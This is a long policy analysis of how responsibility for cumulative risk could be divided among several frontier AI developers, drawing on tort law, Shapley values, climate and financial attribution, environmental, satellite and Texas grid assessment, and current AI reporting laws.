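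Courts have long recognised this problem. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. Many legal scholars prefer a more precise rule, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. All three developers count as causes under this rule, because A's release is enough by itself, and B's and C's are enough together but not separately. The rule doesn't measure how much each developer contributed.

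Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, do give an amount for each developer. The method takes every order in which the three developers could release their models one at a time, assigns the harm in each order to the release that first makes it possible, and averages the results. A's release makes the harm possible in four of the six orders, C's when B comes first and A last, and B's when C comes first and A last. A is therefore assigned four-sixths of the harm (66.7%), and B and C one-sixth each (16.7%).

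These shares add up to the total harm, developers that contribute in the same way get equal shares, and a developer whose release never makes any difference gets nothing. The method also works for risk before anyone has been harmed. In the earlier example of three equally capable models, each company's added risk was 2 percentage points or 0.1, depending on the baseline. The Shapley value gives each company about 0.77 points, and the three shares add up to the actual increase of 2.3 points.

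But the result depends on assumptions about what would have happened in worlds that nobody has observed:

| Assumption | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A, B's and C's models do the full damage of 100 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Without A, B's and C's models do damage of only 50 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| B would not have released its model unless A had | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A fourth developer, D, also releases a model as dangerous as A's | 41.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
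| A model as dangerous as A's was already public and counts as part of the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, D is assigned the remaining 41.7. In the last row, the damage would have happened without any of the three developers, so none of it is attributed to them. The actual events could be the same in the first three rows, with all three models released and a harm of 100. A's lawyers would argue for the first row, and B's for the third. The evidence that could settle which row applies, such as B's internal discussion of its launch date, is mostly private.

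The result also depends on what counts as a single developer. If B and C merged, either A or the merged company could cause the harm alone, so each would get a share of 50. A's share would fall from 66.7 to 50 even though no model had changed.

Treating every order of release as equally likely is another choice. An alternative is to use the real order, which means measuring marginal risk against the models already available. If A released first, one could argue that it made the harm possible and should answer for all of it. This method assigns A no responsibility if it released last, because its release added nothing to the risk.

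A full Shapley calculation for five developers needs an estimate of the harm in 32 situations, one for each combination of developers that might have released, including none. Only one of those situations happened, and the industry can't be rerun to observe the others. Machine-learning researchers often use Shapley values to work out which inputs influenced a model's answer, but they can run the model again with different inputs. No published work appears to use Shapley values to divide real harm among frontier developers.

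### How courts divide responsibility

When several parties are responsible for the same harm, courts must decide who pays the victim. They have developed several rules for this, which differ most when some of the parties can't pay or the victim can't identify them.

Under **joint liability**, the victim can collect the full amount from any responsible party, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. If A, B and C were jointly liable for the damage of 100, the victim could collect all of it from C, even if C's share was only 16.7. If A was bankrupt, B and C would have to cover A's share too. The rule protects victims, but it can cost a wealthy company far more than its share of the damage.

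A California case from 1948 extended this idea to defendants who may not have caused the harm. Two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show the shot wasn't his. This seems a reasonable model for cases where an agent from one of two developers did the damage and only the developers have the logs. The rule would give the innocent developer a strong reason to produce its logs.

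**Market-share liability.** In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered claims about DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. Around 200 companies had made it, and the daughters couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the supply, with each company paying in proportion to its share of the market.

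This worked because the pills were essentially identical, whereas AI models differ. A developer with 5% of users and no safeguards might account for most of the misuse, while one with 40% and good safeguards might account for very little. Charging companies by market share would also give them little reason to be careful, since better safeguards wouldn't reduce what they owe.

**The asbestos cases.** Mesothelioma is a cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after exposure. Many British workers who developed it had worked for several employers that wrongly exposed them, and medical science couldn't tell whose asbestos had started the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing a worker's risk of the disease.

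In 2006 the same court held in *Barker v Corus* that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had contributed. Within three months, Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable for the full amount. If three employers had contributed equally to the risk and two were bankrupt, the victim would receive a third of the damages under the court's rule and the full amount, from the remaining employer, under Parliament's. The medical evidence is the same in both cases, so the court and Parliament disagreed about who should bear the cost of the bankrupt employers' shares.

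Courts could extend liability for increasing a risk to AI, for instance where a terrorist had used several chatbots and nobody could tell which answer mattered. But courts have kept the exception narrow, and in the asbestos cases they knew what substance had caused the disease. With AI, it may be unclear whether any model made a difference.

### What AI liability scholars propose

Much of the work on AI liability concerns the companies in one supply chain, such as the developer of a model, the business that builds a product on it, and the customer who uses that product. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission considered harm from several connected products. It proposed making the companies jointly liable if they had cooperated to provide the products as a single commercial and technological unit, and the victim could show that some part of the unit had caused the damage but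 not which part. That rule would suit an agent that one company sells with another's model inside it, but not two rivals whose models a criminal had combined without their knowledge.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly liable to the victim. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. To hold a company jointly liable, the victim must still prove that its product was defective and caused the damage.

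Other proposals try to avoid disputes about shares. Trout finds that insurance works best as a form of regulation alongside no-fault liability, under which victims needn't prove carelessness, or exclusive liability, under which the law directs every claim to one party. Nuclear law in many countries imposes exclusive liability by making the plant's operator pay even if a supplier was at fault. A similar rule for AI could direct claims to the developer and stop it from blaming the businesses that use its model. But the rule wouldn't settle a case involving two developers, because the law would still have to assign the claim to one of them or make both pay.

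Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should cover the rest. This would give each company a financial reason to watch its rivals. But careful companies would have to pay for damage caused by careless ones, and somebody would still have to identify the company that caused the catastrophe.

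### Borrowing from climate science and finance

Climate scientists and financial economists have gone furthest in calculating one company's share of a joint harm. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin connected the emissions of individual fossil fuel companies to economic losses from extreme heat. They ran a climate model with all emissions, then without one company's. They translated the difference in global temperature into changes in local heat, and those changes into lost economic output. They concluded that emissions linked to Chevron had very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020.

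Financial economists developed their measures after the 2008 crisis, when the collapse of some banks endangered the rest. Adrian and Brunnermeier's measure, CoVaR, starts from value at risk, which is the loss that a bank or financial system has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. They define a bank's contribution to the system's risk as the difference between the system's value at risk when the bank is in distress and when the bank is in its normal state. If those figures were $130 billion and $100 billion, the bank's contribution would be $30 billion.

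Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements used Shapley values instead. They estimated the risk of every possible group of banks and averaged the risk each bank added to the groups it could join.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate attribution | Each company's emissions, a climate model, and estimates of how heat affects output | Losses linked to one company, in dollars, with a range | Another company might have sold the same fuel, and customers chose to burn it |
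| CoVaR | Frequent market and balance-sheet data for each bank | The rise in the system's potential loss when one bank is in distress | It measures association, which may come from a shared cause |
| Shapley values for banks | Each bank's size, chance of default and likely losses, and how defaults are related | Shares that add up to the system's total risk | The shares depend on a model of groups of banks that have never existed by themselves |

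The climate method suits emissions better than AI because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by almost the same amount whichever company emits it, and warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. A company's estimated contribution is therefore similar whether one removes the company first or last. Equal amounts of training compute, by contrast, can produce a well-protected model or one that helps anybody who asks, so compute is not an equivalent unit. Where harm has a threshold, as in the example of A, B and C, the order of removal also matters a great deal.

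The objection to the climate method closely resembles the argument that a rival would have released a similar model anyway. Callahan and Mankin's calculation removes a company's emissions and leaves everyone else's unchanged. This estimates a well-defined quantity, the effect of those emissions, but not how warm the world would be if the company had never existed. An assessor of AI developers would have to state which of the two a figure estimates.

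CoVaR would be difficult to apply to AI catastrophes because it needs a long record that includes periods of company distress, and none exists. It might work for outages, which are frequent and easy to time. But an assessor could find that other services tended to fail whenever OpenAI's did only because they shared a cloud provider. Adrian and Brunnermeier caution that their measure doesn't distinguish a bank's causal effect from the effect of a common factor.

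The Shapley method for banks fits the question best, because it divides a total risk that includes the links between companies. But regulators can estimate a bank's chance of default from decades of data, and nobody has comparable figures for frontier developers. The estimated total would therefore be unreliable, and each developer's share would be no more reliable than the total.

### Effects that leave no trail

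All these methods start from a harm that somebody can observe or at least model. Pressure on competitors is harder to attribute because it acts through other companies' decisions. In the earlier example, a sixth developer's arrival raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 4.90% to 6.80%, partly because the original five cut their testing. By the but-for test, the newcomer caused the whole rise of 1.90 percentage points. By the same test, the original five caused 0.95 points of it, because the chance would have been 5.85% if they had kept testing as before. The two figures add up to 2.85 points, so the test counts half of the rise twice.

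The pressure also runs in both directions. Company A hurries because of Company B's last launch, which B had brought forward because of an earlier launch by A, so the result of the calculation depends on which launch it starts from. There is no log entry for a test that a company decided not to run, and executives may not know how much a rival influenced them. Entering a market is normally lawful, even if it makes competitors nervous, so a court would have little reason to divide the blame.

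Changes in the labour market are hard to attribute to one developer for a different reason. Suppose a firm stops hiring junior staff after buying an assistant that sends each task to whichever of three companies' models is cheapest. None of the three companies is a but-for cause, because without its model the assistant would have used the other two. The firm also made its own decision, perhaps influenced by interest rates or weak sales. An economist might estimate AI's total effect on hiring across thousands of firms by comparing occupations that use AI more with those that use it less. Dividing that total among developers, however, would require estimating employment separately for each combination of developers.

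Market-share liability needs only the total harm and each company's sales. It would divide the job losses among developers without counting the jobs and cheaper services that the same models created. Those benefits are just as hard to attribute to one developer, and some of them go to people other than those who lost jobs.

### Does regulation need attribution?

The argument for attributing harm to individual developers is mainly about incentives. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $10 million and prevent an expected $30 million of harm to other people. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes will take the precaution. If five developers share every loss equally, that developer would pay only $6 million of the $30 million, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. Collective charges can compensate victims, but they weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

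Attribution also matters because a government shouldn't punish a company without establishing what it did, and engineers can't repair a fault without knowing where it came from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. Such reports would help show which safeguards had failed, even without a lawsuit.

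But regulators in most fields don't wait until they can attribute harm. Speed limits apply to every driver, though nobody can say which speeding driver would have caused the next crash. A regulator could likewise require every developer to isolate its cyber tests from the internet, report breaches quickly and let outsiders inspect its records. Such rules can reduce risks that no court could trace to one company. They can also work before anything goes wrong, which is essential when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for.

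Australia's response to the Medicare breach combines both approaches. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers whose models engage in harmful conduct that they didn't take reasonable steps to stop. These are still plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

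To convict a developer of the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to prove that its model acted and that the developer had not been careful enough, but not how much of the harm it caused, so two developers could both be guilty over the same incident. The offence might still miss cases in which a criminal gets innocent-looking help from one company's model and completes the crime with another's, because the first model may have done nothing that counts as harmful conduct.

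Insurance also faces the problem of attributing risk to individual developers. Trout suggests that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the major developers, should cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The members would share one another's losses, so they would have good reason to inspect one another. But if they all paid the same premium, a careless member would pass most of its costs to the rest. To avoid that, the insurer would have to estimate each member's risk in advance, though a rough ranking might be enough for setting premiums.

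How much attribution a regulator needs depends on what it wants to do. To punish a developer, it has to show whose system acted and what the developer did wrong. To compensate victims, it can make several companies jointly liable and let them argue about their shares afterwards. To limit the industry's total risk, it has to divide the limit among developers by deciding how much risk each may create in future. A legislature can decide that without first settling who caused which past harm.

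## How other fields assess many projects together

Planners have long had to judge how many projects a river, a radio band or a power grid can take at once. Three systems are close to the task of reviewing many companies' plans together: environmental assessment, the rules on satellite interference, and the studies grid operators make before connecting large customers. Whole-site nuclear assessment and the systemic-risk measures used in finance address related problems but are less similar to this task.

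### Many small harms to one river

In most environmental reviews, officials start with a project and work out what it would do to its surroundings. In a cumulative effects assessment, they start with something people want to protect, such as the salmon in a river, and work out what all the projects together would do to it. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that oversees environmental reviews by US federal agencies, described the method in a 1997 handbook. Its eleven steps come down to five:

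1. Choose what to protect.
2. Set boundaries in space and time, such as the whole river basin over 30 years.
3. List the past, present and foreseeable projects that affect it.
4. Compare their combined effect with a threshold.
5. Decide who must reduce the harm, and by how much.

Suppose the salmon need a summer flow of at least 10 cubic metres per second. The river naturally carries 20, and existing users take 6, which leaves 14. Three new farms each apply to take 2. Any one of them would leave 12, so each would pass a separate review, but all three together would leave only 8. The authority can give out only 4. It could allow each farm 1.33, or give 2 to each of the first two applicants and nothing to the third. Biologists can supply the minimum flow, but they can't say which division is fair.

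The United States made this kind of analysis a general duty in 1978. Regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) defined a cumulative impact as a project's effect when added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertakes them. It covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". The Trump administration deleted the definition in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. The idea survives in case law. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a cumulative effect on one region. But each agency now has more freedom to decide how broadly to assess cumulative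 effects.

The Supreme Court widened that freedom in May 2025, in a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board, which approved the line, for not properly analysing the extra drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0. According to ELR's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), NEPA didn't require the board to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that an agency may also leave out effects beyond its control. Courts must now accept an agency's choices about scope and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial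 Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA*).

The case concerned the knock-on effects of one railway, not the combined effects of several independent projects, so it didn't abolish cumulative assessment. But it does make it harder to challenge an agency that sets narrow boundaries for its assessment. NEPA also governs only procedure, so in the river example, a federal agency could report that the three farms would leave too little water for the salmon and then approve all three, unless another law stopped it.

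A 2001 European Union directive requires authorities to assess whole plans and programmes, such as a regional transport plan, before adopting them, and the assessment must cover cumulative effects. Changes cost less at that stage because few companies have spent much on individual projects. The authority must take the findings into account but doesn't have to follow them. A stricter rule applies to certain nature sites, where authorities may normally approve a project only if they are certain that it won't damage the site, alone or in combination with other plans and projects.

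The Netherlands broke that rule in how it approved projects that release nitrogen. Nitrogen pollution from farms, traffic and building sites damages heaths and bogs. From 2015, a national programme estimated how far this pollution would fall in the coming years and let new projects use up part of the expected reduction before it happened. Many projects that added only a little nitrogen just had to notify the authorities. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a country can't rely on future improvements that aren't yet certain, and the highest Dutch administrative court struck the programme down in May 2019. According to press reports, the judgment put about 18,000 projects in doubt.

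A cumulative limit can change decisions on a large scale when it is legally binding. Good figures on how often cumulative assessments change decisions are hard to find. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that agencies had little data even on how many NEPA reviews they carried out. It cited CEQ's estimate that about 95% of reviews used a short procedure for types of project that normally have no significant effect. Small contributions therefore rarely get a detailed examination, although cumulative assessments are meant to catch them.

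Canada's record with cumulative assessment is discouraging. Duinker and Greig reviewed the country's practice in 2006 and argued that it might be doing more harm than good, partly because officials assessed projects one at a time and focused on approval instead of on how much a region could bear. Even a clear finding may not change the outcome. In July 2013, a review panel found that expanding the Jackpine oil sands mine in Alberta would contribute to significant cumulative harm to wetlands, old forest and caribou. The federal government approved the expansion that December, saying the harm was justified in the circumstances.

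### Satellite limits that assume three and a half systems

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a dish on a roof can point at it permanently. Constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink use lower orbits, so their satellites move across the sky. When one passes near the line between the dish and the geostationary satellite while transmitting on the same frequency, it can drown out the geostationary satellite's signal.

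The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio frequencies, limits this interference with a measure called equivalent power flux-density. The measure adds up the power that all of a constellation's satellites deliver to each square metre at the dish, giving less weight to signals from the side. The ITU explains that fixed limits let a new constellation share frequencies without negotiating separately with every geostationary system.

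The ITU derived a limit for each constellation from the total interference that a geostationary system could tolerate, assuming an effective maximum of 3.5 constellations. The number can be a fraction because a constellation that transmits well below its limit, or rarely near the same dish, counts as less than one.

For example, under the ITU's *Annex 1 to Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-15)*, the total for a 60-centimetre dish in one set of bands may exceed −168.6 decibels (relative to one watt per square metre) for at most 10% of the time. Dividing a power by 3.5 lowers it by 5.4 decibels, so each constellation's limit is −174 decibels. Strong peaks from different constellations seldom coincide, so for peaks the allowed time is divided instead of the power. The total may exceed −160.4 decibels for 0.03% of the time, so each constellation may do so for about 0.009%.

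If more constellations arrive and all transmit steadily at their limits, the total grows in proportion:

| Constellations at their limit | Total, as a share of the permitted total | Difference in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | −2.4 |
| 4 | 114% | +0.6 |
| 7 | 200% | +3.0 |
| 14 | 400% | +6.0 |

An operator submits a technical description of its constellation through its national government, and ITU staff check it against the limits for a single system. Those limits don't tighten as more constellations are approved, so fourteen operators could all comply while their combined interference was four times too high. In practice, many constellations transmit below their limits, so the excess would be smaller and might not occur.

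In the 2015 version of Resolution 76, which contains the total limits, the ITU considered it likely that the number of constellations would stay small but acknowledged that their combined interference might still exceed the limits. The resolution makes governments jointly responsible for keeping their operators' combined interference within the limits and for reducing it promptly if it exceeds them, but it has no formula for how much each must cut.

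The revision adopted at the ITU's 2023 conference adds that governments would need to collaborate through consultation meetings. In one proposal to the conference, the purpose of these meetings was for governments to evaluate the total together and take measures to stay within it. Such meetings can work. Operators of navigation satellites have held them since 2003 to protect a radio system that aircraft use to measure distance. They count only constellations with solid evidence of progress, such as binding contracts to build and launch satellites, so a speculative filing can't use up part of the total.

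The total has proved much harder to calculate for internet constellations, because it depends on where thousands of satellites are and which are transmitting. In 2015 the resolution still called for procedures to keep operators within the total and techniques for measuring an excess. In October 2025, 25 years after the ITU adopted the limits, a simplified method for estimating the total was still in a working document (ITU, 2025). That same month the satellite company SES submitted a *Proposed overview process for evaluating compliance with aggregate epfd limits* (2025).

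Operators also disagree about how much protection the limits should give older systems from newer ones, even though the units are precise. The 2023 conference declined to put the limits up for possible revision in 2027, according to de Selding's *WRC-23 gives GEO fleet operators near-term victory over non-GEO satellites' power limits*. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX argued afterwards that an update in 2027 was still possible, and that Viasat, which operates geostationary satellites, rejected that reading.

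### From single studies to group studies

Before a grid operator connects a large customer or power station, engineers simulate whether the network can handle the connection. They traditionally studied requests one at a time. But the result of each study depends on which other projects go ahead, so when one withdraws or changes, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for neighbouring projects. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered American transmission companies to study new power stations in groups and divide the cost of grid upgrades according to each project's impact.

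Texas approved a similar change for large electricity users in June 2026. Most of the state has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs under the supervision of the state's Public Utility Commission. In its *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT blames the old method for repeated studies, poor coordination between transmission companies and a growing backlog. Large users' requests for power then totalled more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 89% of it for data centres, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). That was over five times the highest demand the grid had served.

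To enter the first group study, called Batch Zero, most projects had to show they had a right to use their land, supply technical data and a schedule of their planned demand, and post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt (MW), or $25 million for a 500 MW data centre. ERCOT then planned to simulate all the qualifying projects together, look for new power lines that would relieve bottlenecks, and tell each customer how much power it could have in each year.

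The rules prevent a project's allocation from falling over time. If the grid could supply a 500 MW project with 300 MW in 2028, 200 MW in 2029 and 500 MW in 2030, the project would get 200 MW in both 2028 and 2029. If only 80 MW were available in 2028, it would get nothing that year, because the usual minimum for a project of that size is 100 MW. Customers would have 30 days to sign an agreement, and ERCOT would then repeat the analysis with those that remained.

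ERCOT also had to decide which of the old individual studies it could still trust. It ranked the projects by when they had met certain requirements. A project's study stays valid only if its calculations included every higher-ranked project in the area it examined, so even a competent study can become invalid because it omitted one.

### The Texas pause

Group studies depend on a realistic list of projects, and in Texas many requests were probably speculative. On 3 August 2026, about three weeks after Batch Zero's rules took effect, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project seeking a connection. ERCOT halted Batch Zero and stopped approving new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, but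 the order added requirements and changed the schedule. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans for limiting noise and traffic (*Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, National Law Review, 2026).

By then the requests had reached 474 GW, compared with a record demand of 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. ERCOT carried on sorting projects during the pause and produced a provisional result in September, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives:

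| Group | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without further study | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| To be studied together | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Left out of Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The entry rules removed about three-fifths of the requested power before anyone simulated its effects. The remaining 194 GW was still more than twice the record demand.

In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed issuing them in mid-November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But by 28 November National Law Review had found no sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. A permit is of little use to a data centre that needs the grid and can't connect to it. ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission a week later. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres.

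The audit did collect information that the state had previously struggled to get. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects responded to a survey of more than 250 questions. When ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, only six were willing. Companies will evidently give a regulator detailed information when they must do so to connect to the grid, but few will agree to make it public.

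The pause shows that a government can stop a whole industry's new connections while it works out the total. The pause also delayed the group study meant to establish what the grid could support. The audit covered electricity, water and effects on local communities, but not the risks of the AI models that the data centres would train or run.

### When data centres leave the grid together

A grid with enough capacity for every data centre may still be vulnerable to how they all react to the same fault. On 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Data centre demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 MW, even though no dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds and the grid's protective equipment worked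 as it should.

The data centres had disconnected themselves. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces most of the loss to controls that count voltage dips. These controls typically switch a data centre to backup power after three dips in a minute, and it stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid for hours.

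Power stations keep generating when demand disappears, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of so much demand. They brought the voltage back to normal that evening without serious trouble.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on one line in Northern Virginia. The regional grid operator PJM and the utility Dominion found that 2,970 MW of data centre demand first switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect. Overall demand fell by about 3,800 MW. The first wave had a common cause, while the second was an interaction, because some data centres' reactions triggered others. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, well within the 30 allowed by the standards.

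Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, argues that each data centre's settings were a sensible way to protect its own computers. But companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their equipment reacted in the same way. NERC's investigation supports this account of the 2024 event, but the explanation for the 2026 event is still preliminary.

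To limit this danger, Texas's Batch Zero rules require that certain faults cut off no more than 1,000 MW of demand. That limit counts only customers who lose power because the fault takes out their line, so it wouldn't have prevented the events in Virginia, where the data centres disconnected themselves. Since August 2026, Texas has had separate rules for that problem, which specify the voltage dips large users must tolerate. Nationally, FERC has ordered NERC to submit its first binding standards for data centres by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect requirements on tolerating dips until 2027.

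### What an assessor of AI could borrow

Interference and electrical load have agreed units and physical limits. Catastrophic AI risk has neither.

| | River | Satellites | Texas grid | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Cubic metres per second | Watts per square metre at the dish | Megawatts | None in general use |
| Basis of the limit | What the salmon need | What receivers can tolerate | What lines can carry and the grid can balance | How much risk society accepts |
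| Who can see everyone's plans | The authority, for known projects | The ITU, from filings | ERCOT, from applications | No single body |

A megawatt is the same quantity whichever company uses it, so ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can add up companies' requests for power and divide the available supply among them. Training compute is just as easy to add up, but it doesn't measure risk. Engineers can also test a power line's capacity if a company disputes it, but if a government limited the AI industry's catastrophic risk to 1% a year, nobody could measure whether developers were complying.

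The environmental method depends less on a common unit, because assessors look at one thing they want to protect at a time. For AI, they could choose hospitals, estimate how many simultaneous cyberattacks a region's hospitals could withstand, and compare that number with the number of attacks that all available models together might make possible. Making these estimates would be difficult but not absurd, since hospitals have already experienced cyberattacks. The method would help much less with loss of control, because there is no record of smaller harms from which to estimate a threshold.

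ERCOT's test for old studies does not need a unit. Under a similar test, an AI regulator could treat a developer's risk assessment as out of date if a rival had since released a model that changed the result. The opposite approach, following the Seven County ruling, would let whoever assesses one developer leave out projects that other companies control. This would be simpler, but it would omit the effects that a cumulative assessment is meant to find.

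Another useful practice is to assume the worst when information is missing. Under ERCOT's guidance, if a data centre's settings are in doubt, planners assume that it will disconnect whenever the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds or more, and won't return during the simulation. A company that documents better performance gets credit for it. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a model's safeguards are weak until its developer provides evidence, which would give secretive companies a reason to cooperate. The evidence would be less conclusive than it is for data centres, though, because attackers look for new ways to defeat safeguards.

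The satellite rules show why a regulator that divides a limit on AI risk among developers should decide in advance how their shares will shrink when a new developer enters. Otherwise each new developer would start the same argument that satellite operators are having now, but with no way to measure the total risk.

Group studies would be too slow for individual models. ERCOT collected the last applications for Batch Zero in July 2026 and, before the pause, planned to report about nine months later, in April 2027. Between 22 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released at least three models. Group studies would suit data centres better because companies plan them years ahead, but an assessor would have to estimate risk before knowing what models the data centres would run.

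The Dutch nitrogen programme is a warning for regulators that want to allow growth now in return for better protection later. Developers might ask to release more capable models this year because they expect stronger safeguards next year. If the safeguards came late, a regulator could still order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but couldn't recall an open-weight one.

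## Current rules and proposals for reviewing total growth

Before ERCOT began its group study, it required every large customer to describe its building plans. No government collects comparable information about frontier AI. Current laws require each developer to report on its own models, so an official who wanted a total would have to assemble it from those reports.

### What developers must report

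| Law | What the developer assesses | What it reports | How officials combine the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Models that cross the threshold, and serious incidents | The European Commission publishes a list of the models |
| California's SB 53 | Each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus the catastrophic risk from in-house use | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents, and regular summaries of in-house risk | From 2027, an annual anonymised summary of incidents |
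| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | Annual reports by a new state office |

In EU law, "systemic" describes how widely one model's effects could spread, and each developer assesses only its own models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Developers that sign it send a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show its compliance another way.

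The AI Office can compare evidence from several competitors, which no developer can do, but the EU AI Act doesn't oblige it to estimate their combined risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. That power would be hard to use if five models were each acceptable alone but posed too much risk together, because no single model would account for the excess risk.

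California has the clearest provision for combining reports. Its Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports and will summarise them for the public every year. However, most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured. The intrusions that began in Irregular's test environments might not have qualified, even though the same fault affected four developers. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months, but the annual public summary doesn't have to cover them.

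One provision of the California law does suit a cumulative assessment. A developer may disregard the risk from information its model provides only if the public can already get similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). It can't disregard the risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on individual developers. Anthropic wants a federal law to go further than the state laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage at least one independent evaluator. Such reports would widen the assessment from a single model to a whole company, as Anthropic's own Risk Reports already do.

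None of these laws makes a developer report how much computing power it controls. The United States briefly had such a rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reports under a similar rule today would replace many of the satellite images and leaked memos now used to estimate the industry's compute, though they wouldn't measure risk.

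### Expert reviews and government testing

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, covers the whole industry. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the published evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and which safeguards work. The report helps officials see which dangers have good evidence behind them, but it doesn't combine them into one probability or recommend particular laws.

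National institutes produce new evidence by testing models themselves. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published trends from tests of more than 30 models. Its results show how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading across developers, which is useful for tracking misuse. However, the institute's access to unreleased models depends on the companies' consent, as do the US government's testing agreements.

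The World Internet Conference found that the 24 countries it studied were generally weaker at technical evaluation and at checking whether companies comply than at setting up committees and strategies. It recommends that countries coordinate their tests so that results are comparable, track whether companies keep their safety commitments, and share incident reports across borders, all of which an assessor of total risk would need.

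### The main proposals

Most proposals for new rules would act on something easier to observe than total risk, such as test results or computing power.

| Proposal | What it measures | What triggers action | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit for each company | Chance of a catastrophe per month | An estimate above the limit | Independent assessors and the government | The company must lower its risk |
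| Standards body | Dangerous capabilities | A new model reaches the frontier | A body under federal oversight | Testing, and eventually a ban on models that fail |
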